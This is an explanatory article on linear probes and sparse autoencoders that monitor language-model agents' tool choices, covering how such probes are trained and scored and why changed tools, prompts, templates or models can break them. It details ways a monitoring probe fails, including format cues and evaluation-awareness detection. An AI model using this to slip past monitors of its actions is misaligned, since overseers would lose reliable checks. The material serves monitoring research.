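# Why linear probes are retrained for each agent and toolset, and whether sparse autoencoders avoid it

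## What a linear probe reads when an agent chooses a tool

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and predicts something about the model's next action, such as whether it is about to call a tool. A probe trained on one agent's tools may fail on another's, so developers may have to train a new probe for each agent. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a set of features once for a given model, are meant to avoid this retraining.

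### From prompt to decision point

A language model on its own takes in text and generates more text. A developer turns it into an *agent* by adding a system prompt (standing instructions), descriptions of some tools, and software that runs the tool calls the model writes. The agent includes the model and all of these additions, so two quite different agents can share one model. The *toolset* is the set of tools the model can call. Each tool has a name, a description and an argument schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types.

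Suppose an assistant has four tools, `get_weather`, `calculator`, `search_files` and `send_email`, and a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) containing the system prompt, the four tool entries and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier calls. The test software in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 models, passes tool definitions natively to models built for function calling and writes them into the system prompt for the rest. Either way, the descriptions are part of the input, so renaming `get_weather` or adding a fifth tool changes the text the model processes, even when the user's question stays the same.

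The model then writes either an answer or a call, here `get_weather` with "Tokyo" as its argument. If it writes a call, the software runs it and appends the result, and the model chooses again, so a long task contains many such choices. The *decision point* is the position just before the model commits to answering directly or calling a tool. To build their training data, Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, cut each recorded task at every step, so that the probe's input includes everything up to the choice and nothing the model writes in making it.

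Researchers read at different positions, though. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, read at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. Tatsat and Shater average over the last 32 tokens before the action. In their synthetic tests, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, also read at the last prompt token, but their prompt already contains the opening of a tool call, so the model only has to choose which tool to name next. Researchers studying faulty calls read later still. Yeats and colleagues read at the last token of the finished call, well after the decision point but before the software has run anything. Two probes with similar descriptions may therefore be reading at points preceded by very different amounts of text.

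### What the probe takes as input

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms what is there. This running total is the residual stream, which Wu and colleagues call the hidden state. An *activation*, written h, is the list at one layer and one token position.

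The length of the activation vector h depends on the model. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) report 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 for GPT-OSS-20B in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*. A probe trained on one of these models can't accept the other's activations, so it can't be reused unchanged. The open question is whether a probe can be reused when one model serves in several agents. The model's weights and the length of h stay the same across those agents, but the prompts and tools differ, so the values in h do too.

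The probe itself is one line:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The list w contains one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds a constant b and applies sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the probe's estimated probability that the answer to some yes-or-no question is yes. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and p rises as h moves along it. A probe like this, which uses the full activation, is called a *dense probe*.

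To find w and b, researchers need labelled examples: a set of activations, each with y = 1 for yes or y = 0 for no. They then choose the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the N examples and penalises the probe for confident wrong answers. The last term, with its strength λ, penalises large weights. This is logistic regression with L2 regularisation, and the language model itself does not change. The penalty matters because there are usually more weights than examples. Yeats and colleagues have 750 examples per model and train on 70% of them, about 525, against activations with thousands of entries. Sun and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one input and fit it on 900 examples, which makes the imbalance far larger. With so few examples per weight, many different choices of w will separate the training examples, and nothing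 in the fit favours one that tracks the intended concept over one that tracks, say, the wording of a particular tool list.

The probe also depends on its training data in a less visible way. Yeats and colleagues first rescale each number in h to zero mean and unit variance, using the mean and variance from the training calls. They rescale new activations with these same values, even if the new activations have a different mean and variance.

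The probe outputs a score, p, and acting on it requires a *threshold*, usually written τ. Sun and colleagues steer the model by starting its reply with a statement that it can solve the problem directly when p is below τ, and otherwise with a statement that it needs a tool. Raising τ therefore makes the agent skip more tool calls. (One sentence in their paper has this the other way round, but the decision rule is clear.) The threshold is separate from w and b, so moving it changes which scores count as a yes but not the scores themselves.

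### Four things a probe may predict

The formula does not determine which question a probe is trained to answer. In work on agents, it is usually one of four questions, which depend on the toolset to quite different degrees.

*Tool need* is whether the model should call a tool at all. A language model needs a calculator to multiply two trillion-scale numbers, but not to add 12 and 7. Sun and colleagues make the model answer each question without tools, then label the question y = 0 if it succeeds and y = 1 if it fails. That label depends on the question and the model's ability, and hardly at all on how the tools are named or described, though it does presuppose that a suitable tool exists. Tatsat and Shater label tool need differently. They take records of multi-step tasks from an NVIDIA function-calling dataset and mark a step as needing a tool if the reference solution calls one there,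 so their label partly reflects the tools available in each recorded task.

Neither label records whether the model actually calls a tool, and an agent may call a calculator even for 12 + 7. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) fits two separate probes on the same activations, one for whether a tool is necessary and the other for whether the model goes on to call a tool. I think of these as "should" and "will", and it is worth checking which one a claim about tool need refers to.

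*Tool identity* is which tool the model chooses. *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector* (Hapke and Cardozo, 2026), a post on an open-source toolkit from the software company Dataiku, gives an example of two requests on the same topic that need different tools. Asking for a product's latest version number calls for a tool that reads a file, while asking the agent to set that number calls for one that writes to the file. With more than two tools, a linear probe needs a separate w and b for each, and the probe predicts the tool with the highest score. Its possible answers are limited to the toolset it was fitted on, so a probe fitted on four tools has no weights for a fifth.

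*Call error* is whether the call is wrong. If a user asks for a table at 7 in the evening and the agent books one for 7 in the morning, it has picked the right tool and filled in every field, and the call is still a mistake. Yeats and colleagues sort errors into six kinds:

- output that software can't parse
- an argument of the wrong type
- an invented tool or argument name
- a missing argument
- a call where none was necessary
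- a plausible but wrong value

Ordinary software can catch several of these errors by comparing the call with the schema, but it would miss the 7 a.m. booking. Healy and colleagues make their labels by removing the reference call from a recorded conversation, having the model produce its own, and comparing the two by function name and arguments. They also count it as an error when the model skips the tool and makes up the output, which other researchers would classify as a matter of tool need. Their classifier is a small two-layer network, so it isn't strictly a linear probe, but it serves the same purpose. Whether a call is wrong depends on the schema and the request. Experiments are needed to show whether wrong calls still look similar inside the model from one tool to the next.

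*Tool risk* is how much damage the call could do. Looking up an account balance changes nothing, but deleting the account may be impossible to undo. Tatsat and Shater use three tiers: low for read-only lookups, medium for contained writes such as saving a file, and high for logging in, sending messages or running commands. Their probe gives a probability for each tier. They assign the tiers by keywords, which puts 920 distinct tools in the low tier, 27 in the medium and 21 in the high. This is a reasonable way to label nearly a thousand tools, but it makes the labels the probe learns partly a matter of convention. For example, you can't tell from the name `run_report` whether the tool only reads some figures or might also email them to a client. Anyone who adds new tools has to assign them to tiers before checking whether the probe classifies them correctly.

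### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features drawn from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes

z = f(W h + c)

where W is a matrix of learned weights, c is a list of constants, and f sets most of the entries to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and z is normally much longer than h. Hapke and Cardozo use a dictionary four times the length of the activation, which for 4,096 numbers would mean 16,384 features. A second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from z. Training pushes the rebuilt activation to be as close as possible to the original while only a few features are active at a time. The hope is that under this pressure individual features come to stand for things that people can recognise, such as passwords or quantities. No labels enter at any point, and the training involves no notion of a correct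 tool, which is why one might hope that a single dictionary would serve every agent built on the same model.

An SAE does not predict anything by itself, so Tatsat and Shater predict tool need by fitting p = sigmoid(w·z + b), the same classifier as before with features in place of the raw activation. This *SAE probe* has its own w and b, and somebody still has to label examples to fit them. Hapke and Cardozo instead run pairs of requests like the version-number pair through a finished SAE and look for the features that differ, but people still have to say which tool each request calls for. A developer could therefore hope to learn the dictionary once and reuse it, but whether the classifier on top of it also carries over is a separate question.

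### Scoring a probe

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. Many studies instead report *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A made-up example shows how AUROC differs from accuracy at a fixed threshold. Suppose three requests that need a tool score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three that don't score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The request that needs a tool scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six requests correctly. Now suppose a change of prompt halves every score. The order doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But all six scores are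 now below 0.5, so the probe classifies only three requests correctly and misses all three that need a tool. The scores still contain the same information, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore the original accuracy.

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. Yeats and colleagues add that AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing models that fail at different rates. But a probe can have a high AUROC on each of two toolsets and still need a different threshold for each, which someone running a monitor could not tell from the AUROC figures.

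Several of the studies take their test cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which is built from functions that experts curated and users contributed, in several programming languages. It checks calls by parsing their structure, and it also includes cases where the model should abstain and tasks that take several dependent steps. Yeats and colleagues both train and test their main probes on BFCL calls, whereas Tatsat and Shater train on the NVIDIA data alone and test on BFCL. Only the second study's BFCL scores therefore give much evidence of how a probe handles a change of tools.

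## The case that each toolset and agent needs its own probe

A probe gets its weights from one set of examples, which usually share a tool list, a system prompt and a chat format. The fitting procedure doesn't ensure that the weights will still work when one of these changes. A developer who adds tools to an agent, or builds a second agent on the same model, will therefore probably need another probe.

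The claim that each toolset and agent needs its own probe isn't stated outright in the papers where one would expect it. Healy and colleagues train a separate classifier for each language model, because internal representations differ between model families, but they don't argue for a separate classifier for each agent. Hapke and Cardozo contrast SAEs with prompt engineering, with reading the model's written reasoning and with behavioural tests, but don't mention retraining linear probes in their post. The documentation of their toolkit, *Kiji Inspector*, promises a general dictionary of features, but that claim is only about SAEs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of small numerical differences between runs, comes closest with a passing remark that a probe "is trained once per model, task and precision". The dispute is over whether a new toolset counts as a new task. The case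 therefore has to rest on how a change of tools, prompt or model can break a probe. This can happen in six ways, which need different repairs.

### An example with two numbers

A simplified activation with two entries, rather than the thousands in a real one, is enough to show how a probe fails and what fixes it. Suppose a tool-need probe has weights w = (2, 1) and constant b = −2. The first entry tracks how far a request exceeds what the model can do alone, and the second tracks how closely the request's wording matches some tool in the list. The two tended to rise together in the training data, so training gave both entries positive weights.

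Two example requests have wording that matches no tool. The first needs a tool and has the activation (1.5, 0), while the second doesn't and has (0.5, 0). The logit, w·h + b, is 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1 for the first and 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1 for the second. A positive logit means p is above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies both correctly.

Now the developer rewrites all the tool descriptions in broader language, and the second number rises by 2 for every request. The logits become 3 and 1, so the probe flags both requests. But the request that needs a tool still scores higher, and changing b to −4 brings the logits back to 1 and −1. Raising the threshold on p from 0.5 to 0.88 instead would give the same classifications. Moving the cut-off in either way without changing the weights is called *recalibration*.

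Suppose instead that the developer adds a tool called `add_numbers`, and that the second request is "What is 12 plus 7?" The model can still answer it without a tool, but its wording now closely matches one, so its activation moves to (0.5, 3) while the other request stays at (1.5, 0). The logits are now 1 for the request that needs a tool and 2 for the one that doesn't, so any threshold low enough to catch the first will also flag the second. Finding new weights, called *refitting*, solves the problem because the first number in the activation still separates the two requests. With w = (2, 0) and b = −2, the logits are 1 and −1 again. Refitting needs examples of requests whose wording matches a tool but that don't need one, or the reverse.

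If every activation moves by the same vector d, every logit changes by w·d, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. If two activations move by different vectors d₁ and d₂, the gap between their logits changes by w·(d₁ − d₂). Their order flips if this change opposes the original gap and is larger than it, as in the example, where the gap was 2 and the change was 3. A very large shift can therefore be harmless if it is the same for all requests or perpendicular to w, while a smaller one can ruin the probe if it mainly affects negative cases.

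A developer can therefore sometimes recalibrate without labels. If the mix of requests stays the same, the average activation moves by d, so the developer can compute w·d from the old and new averages. But if the new agent receives a larger share of requests that need tools, that also moves the average, and the correction overshoots.

Neither repair helps when the correct answer has changed. Suppose the first request needed a search tool, and the database behind that tool no longer covers the topic. The tool's description hasn't changed, so the activation is still (1.5, 0) and the logit is still 1, but calling the tool is now useless. Refitting on the old labels would only reproduce the old probe. Somebody has to *relabel*, which means collecting new answers and refitting the probe on them.

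| What changes | What goes wrong | Cheapest repair that can work |
|---|---|---|
| A tool joins the list | A tool-identity probe has no output for it | Relabel, with examples of the new tool |
| Tool descriptions or the system prompt | Activations move | Recalibrate if they move together, refit if they don't |
| A cue stops going with the label | The ranking breaks | Refit on examples that separate cue from label |
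| The meaning of the label | Old labels are wrong | Relabel |
| The chat template | The probe reads at a different kind of token | Move the reading position, or refit there |
| The model | The weights apply to different coordinates | Refit, and relabel if the labels depend on the model |

### New tools and new descriptions

The argument is simplest for tool identity. Wu and colleagues fitted a probe to 14 airline tools from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Across five models, it identified the right tool 61 to 89% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. If that agent were given a fifteenth tool for rebooking groups, the probe would still assign every group request to one of the original 14. It might do so with high confidence, because the usual way of converting scores to probabilities makes the 14 probabilities add up to 1 for any request.

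When a tool is added, keeping the old weights and fitting only a new w and b for it can work if the new tool handles requests that no tool handled before. But if it takes over some requests that used to go to a general tool for changing flights, the old examples of those requests are now mislabeled, and the old tool's boundary has to change too.

This part of the case is true by construction, but it applies only to some probes. Probes for tool need, call error and tool risk have a fixed set of answers, so a new tool doesn't require a new output. The case for retraining those probes has to depend on differences in the activations.

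Editing the system prompt or a tool entry can change the activation at the decision point even if the correct answer stays the same. Only measurement can show how much the activation changes and whether it changes in the same way for all requests.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe's direction depends on the wording around a task. He studied evaluation awareness, which is whether a model detects that it is being tested, so the experiment involved no tools. He wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then put identical task text in each. For each pair of test and ordinary framings, he took the difference between the average activations under the two as a direction, which gave 36 directions for each of ten models.

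He then compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the tasks, have a similarity of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs have a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Reading only the last token gives almost the same figure, 0.35, which suggests that the low similarity doesn't come from framing words leaking into the average over the whole prompt. Only 27% of the variation in the directions is common to all the framings.

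One task is enough to recover a framing's direction almost perfectly, so when a developer trains a probe on a single agent, the probe's weights will settle as more examples are collected under the same prompt. The probe has then found the concept as that prompt expresses it, but the developer may take the stable weights as a sign that it has found the concept in general.

There are two reasons not to apply the 0.37 directly to tools, though. First, the framing defines the label in Noël's design, so changing the framing also changes what the probe is meant to detect. Rewriting a tool description has much less effect on whether a tool is needed. Second, probes with different directions can give the same classifications. The weights (2, 1) and (2, 0) in the example point in different directions but classify the original pair of requests identically. A low cosine shows that retraining would find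 different weights, but not that the old ones fail.

### Cues that held only in training

Worse, the probe may never have learned the intended concept. If every high-risk tool in the training data has a name starting with `delete_`, a probe can score perfectly by detecting that word. It will then flag the harmless `delete_draft` and miss `purge_records`, which is high-risk.

The clearest measurement of this kind of failure again comes from research on evaluation awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines a probe trained to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with the test prompts in typical benchmark formats such as multiple choice. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in those formats, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting ordinary prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the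 rigid template rather than the style of the language.

They then trained a new probe on paired data, in which the format no longer revealed the answer. Its error on the reformatted prompts was 7.2%, and it recognised all of the test prompts written in casual language. The activations had evidently contained the distinction all along, but the first probe could fit its training set without using it. This result supports the case for retraining, because it confirms that a probe trained on one format can fail almost completely on another. But a single probe trained on varied formats fixed the problem, so the researchers did not need a separate probe for each format.

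Tool names are a plausible cue of this sort. Wu and colleagues found that a model's choice of tool depends mostly on a single direction in the activation, the one the output layer uses to produce the first token of the tool's name. Pushing the activation along that direction alone redirected the choice 93 to 100% of the time. Renaming `get_weather` to `forecast_lookup` changes the first token and therefore the direction. A tool-identity probe fitted just before the model writes the name could easily have learned to detect the upcoming word, in which case it would need refitting after a rename even though the tool does the same thing.

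To refit a probe on paired data, a developer can rewrite existing examples and usually keep their labels, because changing a format or name doesn't change the right answer. The hard part is guessing in advance which cues the probe relies on.

### Labels that depend on the toolset

Sometimes a rewrite does change whether a question needs a tool. For example, two customer-support agents might be built on the same model, one with the refund policy in its system prompt and one that has to look it up with a search tool. "Can I return these shoes after 40 days?" needs a tool only in the second agent, so neither agent's labels can be used for the other.

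The other targets have the same weakness. A call that passes "tomorrow" as a date is correct for a booking tool that accepts plain language but wrong for one that requires a numeric date. Sending an email is low-risk in a test environment but may be high-risk in a live one. If a question is labeled as needing a tool because the model fails it unaided, as in Sun and colleagues' work, the label changes whenever the model gets better at arithmetic.

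Changing a tool's name or description can change which calls are labelled as errors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 requests and changed one part of the correct tool's definition at a time. With the original definitions, Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or non-existent tool for 22.8% of requests. This rose to 50.4% when the correct tool had an unfamiliar name, such as `msg_dispatch` instead of `send_email`, and to 31.6% when its description was rewritten but its name was kept. The corresponding rates for Qwen-3.5-9B were 19.4%, 47.6% and 29.4%.

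So renaming a tool changes the correct label for "will this model choose the wrong tool?" on at least 27 of every 100 requests, even though the request and the tool's function stay the same. A call-error probe might still work, since a good one would detect that the model is now more likely to go wrong. But the developer can't test or refit the probe with the old labels, and a threshold chosen when a fifth of calls were wrong is unlikely to suit an agent that gets half of them wrong. Software can produce the new labels without human annotators by rerunning the model and comparing its calls with the known correct ones.

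A probe trained on a single toolset can't learn to detect whether the *current* tools can help with a request. The tools never vary in its examples, so "this request needs a calculator" and "this request needs one of the tools on offer" always receive the same label, and training gives the probe no basis for distinguishing them. This weakens one defense of reusable probes, which is that the activation could in principle encode whether the current tools can help, and a probe that reads this would adapt without retraining.

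### Moved positions and changed models

A probe trained on activations at the last token of the prompt is fitted to that particular token. Which token comes last depends on the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the system prompt, the user's turns and the model's turns. A software update can change the template even if the user, the tools and the model stay the same. If the prompt used to end with a marker that opens the reply and now ends with one that opens a block of reasoning, the probe will be applied at a token it wasn't trained on.

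Even a small disturbance at the token a probe reads can break the probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines typos, and cites an earlier study that found typing and grammatical errors in over 40% of real user inputs. A typo sharply rotates the activation at the affected token, but the effect fades within a handful of tokens. A probe that reads only at the affected token breaks, and can be fixed just by reading a few tokens later, when the activations have settled.

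A probe that reads the model's own output also risks giving different results when run settings change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* compares runs that differ only in batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together) or in numerical precision, which can change the words a model writes. At the last prompt token, probe accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 transfers between such settings. At the first few generated tokens, it changed in 74% of transfers, by up to 2.35 points. Where the generated words had diverged, 12.9% of individual verdicts flipped, against 0.076% at the prompt. For the same input text, a probe fitted at one precision worked at another, which weakens the remark about needing a probe for each precision. The results also suggest that call-error probes, which read the finished call, are more exposed to changes in how an agent runs than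 tool-need probes that read the prompt.

Choosing a probe's position is even harder when the model reasons in writing before it acts. *A Few Neurons Reveal Tool-Use Failures* (2026), a blog post about a detector called PRISMS, reports that one signal about tool use appears at the end of the reasoning, not at the end of the prompt. A probe designed for a model that answers immediately would therefore read too early.

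Healy and colleagues tried ten ways of turning activations into classifier input for one agent on Qwen-7B, including the last token alone, the average over the sequence and combinations of several positions. The accuracies all fell between 73.9% and 74.6%. They fitted a new classifier for each method, so the result shows that many positions are good enough if you train there, but not that weights trained at one position work at another.

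The most obvious reason to retrain a probe is a change of model. Even when two models use 4,096 numbers per activation, the seventeenth number in one doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in the other, because each model develops its own internal coordinates during training. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, starts from that model's coordinates, so the old probe is more likely to work. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trains probes to identify which of five hidden concepts a fine-tuned model holds, then tests each probe under other prompting conditions and fine-tuning settings. It reports high accuracy across many of these combinations, compared with 20% for guessing. Fine-tuning or a different prompt is therefore a reason to check a probe, but doesn't by itself show that the probe has stopped working.

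Qi and colleagues nonetheless accept that every model update "requires a probe refresh". They say the developer can reuse the labelled requests for a new version of the same architecture, and only has to extract activations and fit the probe again. That assumes the labels still hold, but their labels depend on which tool the model tends to prefer. If an updated model has different preferences, the developer has to rerun it to relabel the requests before refitting. An SAE depends on the model as a dense probe does, since it is also trained on one model's activations.

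### Tests on tool-calling agents

Much of the evidence so far concerns related problems, and the studies of actual tool calls are less clear-cut. Healy and colleagues built five agents, each with tools suited to its subject: a calculator and assistants for personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping. They drew the requests from Glaive, a public collection of function-calling conversations, and collected 2,411 calls from each of three language models. For each call, they joined final-layer activations from the start of the function name, the arguments (averaged) and the closing bracket. They then trained one classifier per model on the combined calls from all five agents.

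In the table, precision is the share of flagged calls that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong calls that the classifier flagged. The third column gives the accuracy of a rule that approves every call, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong calls.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy if every call is approved | Precision on wrong calls | Recall on wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
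| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The classifiers find a signal, but they miss between 38 and 47% of the wrong calls, and on Qwen-7B two in three of the calls they flag as wrong are correct. Even these figures may overstate how well the classifiers work, because the paper describes holding out 20% of the calls for testing, yet the counts behind its results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B add up to all 2,411.

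Healy and colleagues used one classifier for five agents on the same model. This is mild evidence against needing a separate probe for each agent, but the classifier had seen examples from all five. They never trained on four agents and tested on the fifth, so the study doesn't show whether a probe would work on a new agent without retraining. They list robustness to new tools and a single detector for several model families as future work. They also acknowledge that their labels inherit mistakes from the dataset and don't reliably reflect when two different calls are equivalent.

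Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on the earlier study, tested a similar classifier on new tools in a follow-up, *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* They trained it on Glaive calls and report applying it unchanged to harder BFCL cases. AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.898 on Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.948 to 0.800 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.848 to 0.679 on Llama-3.1-8B.

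All three numbers fall, as expected if probes need retraining, and at the last one the probe is a rather poor detector. But the intervals are wide. For Llama-3.1-8B on BFCL, the 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.83. When the researchers repeated the Glaive test on that model with a smaller sample, they got 0.916 instead of 0.848, so a difference of about 0.05 may mean little. The BFCL cases also involve two to four calls at once, while the training cases had one. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a separate detector that reads attention patterns fell even further than the activation probe, from 0.933 to 0.742. Some of the loss may come from harder test cases. Tatsat and Shater's move from NVIDIA's data to BFCL likewise changes many things at once.

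Work on probes in production doesn't fill the gap, because it is mostly about changes other than a change of tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats probes as misuse monitors that reuse the model's own activations, which takes less compute than having a second language model read the output. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared how well several kinds of probe detect personal information under a realistic shift from synthetic training data to real production data.

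Qi and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They calibrated Wu and colleagues' steering method on the original tool definitions, then tested it on changed ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method cut wrong tool choices by 6.0 percentage points with the original tools but increased them by 3.8 points when the right tool was renamed. This evidence is indirect because a direction that steers a model badly can still work well as a probe.

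### What a new name and description do to a probe

None of these experiments measures how far a working tool probe's AUROC falls when only the system prompt or only one tool's name changes. The closest is a control experiment by Qi and colleagues, which changes a tool's name and description together and keeps the correct label the same.

Their probe detects a conflict between a model's preferred tool and the tools available to it. To find the preferred tool, they removed the tool list and sampled the model's answer ten times. They then fitted a logistic regression at the last input token to separate requests where the preferred tool was available from requests where an equivalent tool with an unrelated name had replaced it. On held-out requests, the probe was right 87.2% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B.

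The probe might only detect unfamiliar names, because every conflict in the training data came with a new tool name and description, while requests without a conflict kept the familiar ones. The researchers therefore added a third condition as a control. If the model's preferred tool was `fetch_weather_info`, the conflict version offered `geo_obs_historical` and the control offered `retrieve_weather_data`. They matched the two for how much of the text had changed, but treated the control as free of conflict because the model could still recognise its preferred tool.

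On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average score was 0.24 for the original tools, 0.41 for the control and 0.81 for a real conflict. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the averages were 0.22, 0.38 and 0.79. The control's harmless change of name and description therefore moved the average about 30% of the way from the original tools' score to that of a real conflict. Both control averages are below the threshold of 0.6 that Qi and colleagues use elsewhere, but they don't show how many individual control cases exceeded it. A threshold of 0.35 would have produced many false alarms.

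The control covers only requests without a conflict, so we can't tell whether scores for real conflicts would have risen by the same amount, as in the example where changing b was enough. Another check suggests that the ranking mostly holds. The researchers split the conflict cases into three groups by how much the tool's text had changed, and within each group higher scores were still associated with more wrong tool choices, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.67. If a probe drifts after a rename, it may therefore make sense to adjust its threshold before retraining its weights.

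## What retraining costs when there are many tools

Suppose a company runs five agents with the same 200 tools and builds a version of each agent on each of two models. If it wants a separate probe for each tool, for example to catch wrong calls to `send_email`, and retrains that probe for each agent and model, it needs 200 × 5 × 2 = 2,000 labelled sets of examples. A tool-need probe makes a single prediction about the whole toolset, so the company would need only 10 sets, one for each agent and model. If the same probe also worked for every agent on a given model, two sets would be enough.

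Fewer probes don't always mean less labelling, though, because the amount depends mainly on whether the examples have to cover each tool. The company could replace each agent's 200 probes with a single tool-identity probe that has 200 outputs, leaving 10 probes in total. But each probe would still need examples of all 200 tools. At 50 examples per tool, the 10 probes would need 100,000 examples, the same as 2,000 separate probes. Ten tool-need probes with 900 examples each, the number that Sun and colleagues used, would need only 9,000.

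### How many tools agents have

Many developers now get tools for their agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools that any compatible agent can call. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found 124,267 distinct servers across 17 marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tool definitions from their source code.

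Agents in practice have far fewer than a million tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five servers and 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 1,856 tools from 100 servers, an average of about 19 each, so eleven servers of that size would supply the 200 tools in the example. Some benchmarks use larger libraries. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) has 527 tools, and the MCP-Zero collection has 2,797.

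Many of these tools do the same job. Tang and colleagues found 18 that send an email through Gmail, with names such as `send_gmail_message` and `gmail_send`, and sorted the whole collection into 58,915 capabilities. Training one probe per capability would cut the number of probes by a factor of about 20. But tools with the same function can have different schemas, so a call that is correct for one may be wrong for another. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) also reports repeated tool names in 73% of 10,831 servers, so a developer can't safely group labels by tool name alone.

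### How often toolsets change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. If the 200 tools in the example changed as much, 109 would be modified or withdrawn, and the company would have to check or discard 1,090 of its 2,000 probes. These percentages cover each server's whole release history, so they aren't yearly rates.

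The most common changes in published packages were new tool descriptions and additional tools. Even a small update can make old labels wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated an update that added a minimum-price argument to a tool for finding train tickets. Before the update, the agent could do no better than a call that ignored the user's minimum price, but afterwards the same call leaves out an argument the tool accepts.

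They also tested 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. This measures availability, not redesign, but an agent can't search with a tool that no longer responds.

The agent's developer may not have made any of these changes. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), the application that runs the agent fetches the latest tool names and descriptions when it restarts its connections to the servers. Users can often change the toolset too. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that 77.2% of 1,723 applications have controls for switching servers or tools on and off. An agent with five servers to switch has 32 possible toolsets, so training one probe per toolset is hard even for a single product.

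### Fitting is cheap and labels are not

If the labels already exist, there is little reason to avoid retraining. Sun and colleagues fit their tool-need probe in seconds on an ordinary processor. At ten seconds each, 2,000 fits would take less than six hours on one machine. Running the probe adds under a millisecond per task, because the model has already computed the activations.

Getting the labels requires running the agent and judging what it did. Sun and colleagues' labels take 900 runs per model, since each model fails on different tasks. They could automate the checking because they had built tasks with known answers. A company's own logs don't include answers, so someone has to judge at each step whether a tool was necessary or the call was right. Tatsat and Shater avoided this work by using a dataset that records a reference action for every step, but a newly written tool won't have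 such a dataset.

The model fees are manageable. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a single evaluation at about $0.26 with DeepSeek-V3.2, an inexpensive model. Even if that covers only one task, 100,000 runs would cost about $26,000, though a more expensive model could cost several times as much.

The work of judging the runs is harder to reduce. Language models can do some of it, but their judgments don't fully match those of people. Liu and colleagues had human experts and three language models rank runs of the same task on three versions of the tools, and the average rank correlations were between 0.73 and 0.85. That may be good enough for comparing agents, but training a probe requires a judgment on every step, and the probe will learn the judge's mistakes too.

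To find out what happens after a call to `delete_account`, a developer also needs a copy of the system in which deleting an account does no harm. *LiveMCPBench* gives some idea of how much work it can take to get tools running. It started from 5,588 server configurations, removed those that required private keys, checked the rest and ended up with 70 servers. A company has the keys to its own tools, so it would lose fewer, but it would still have to build a safe test version of each tool that writes, sends or deletes.

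### The tools that matter most have the fewest examples

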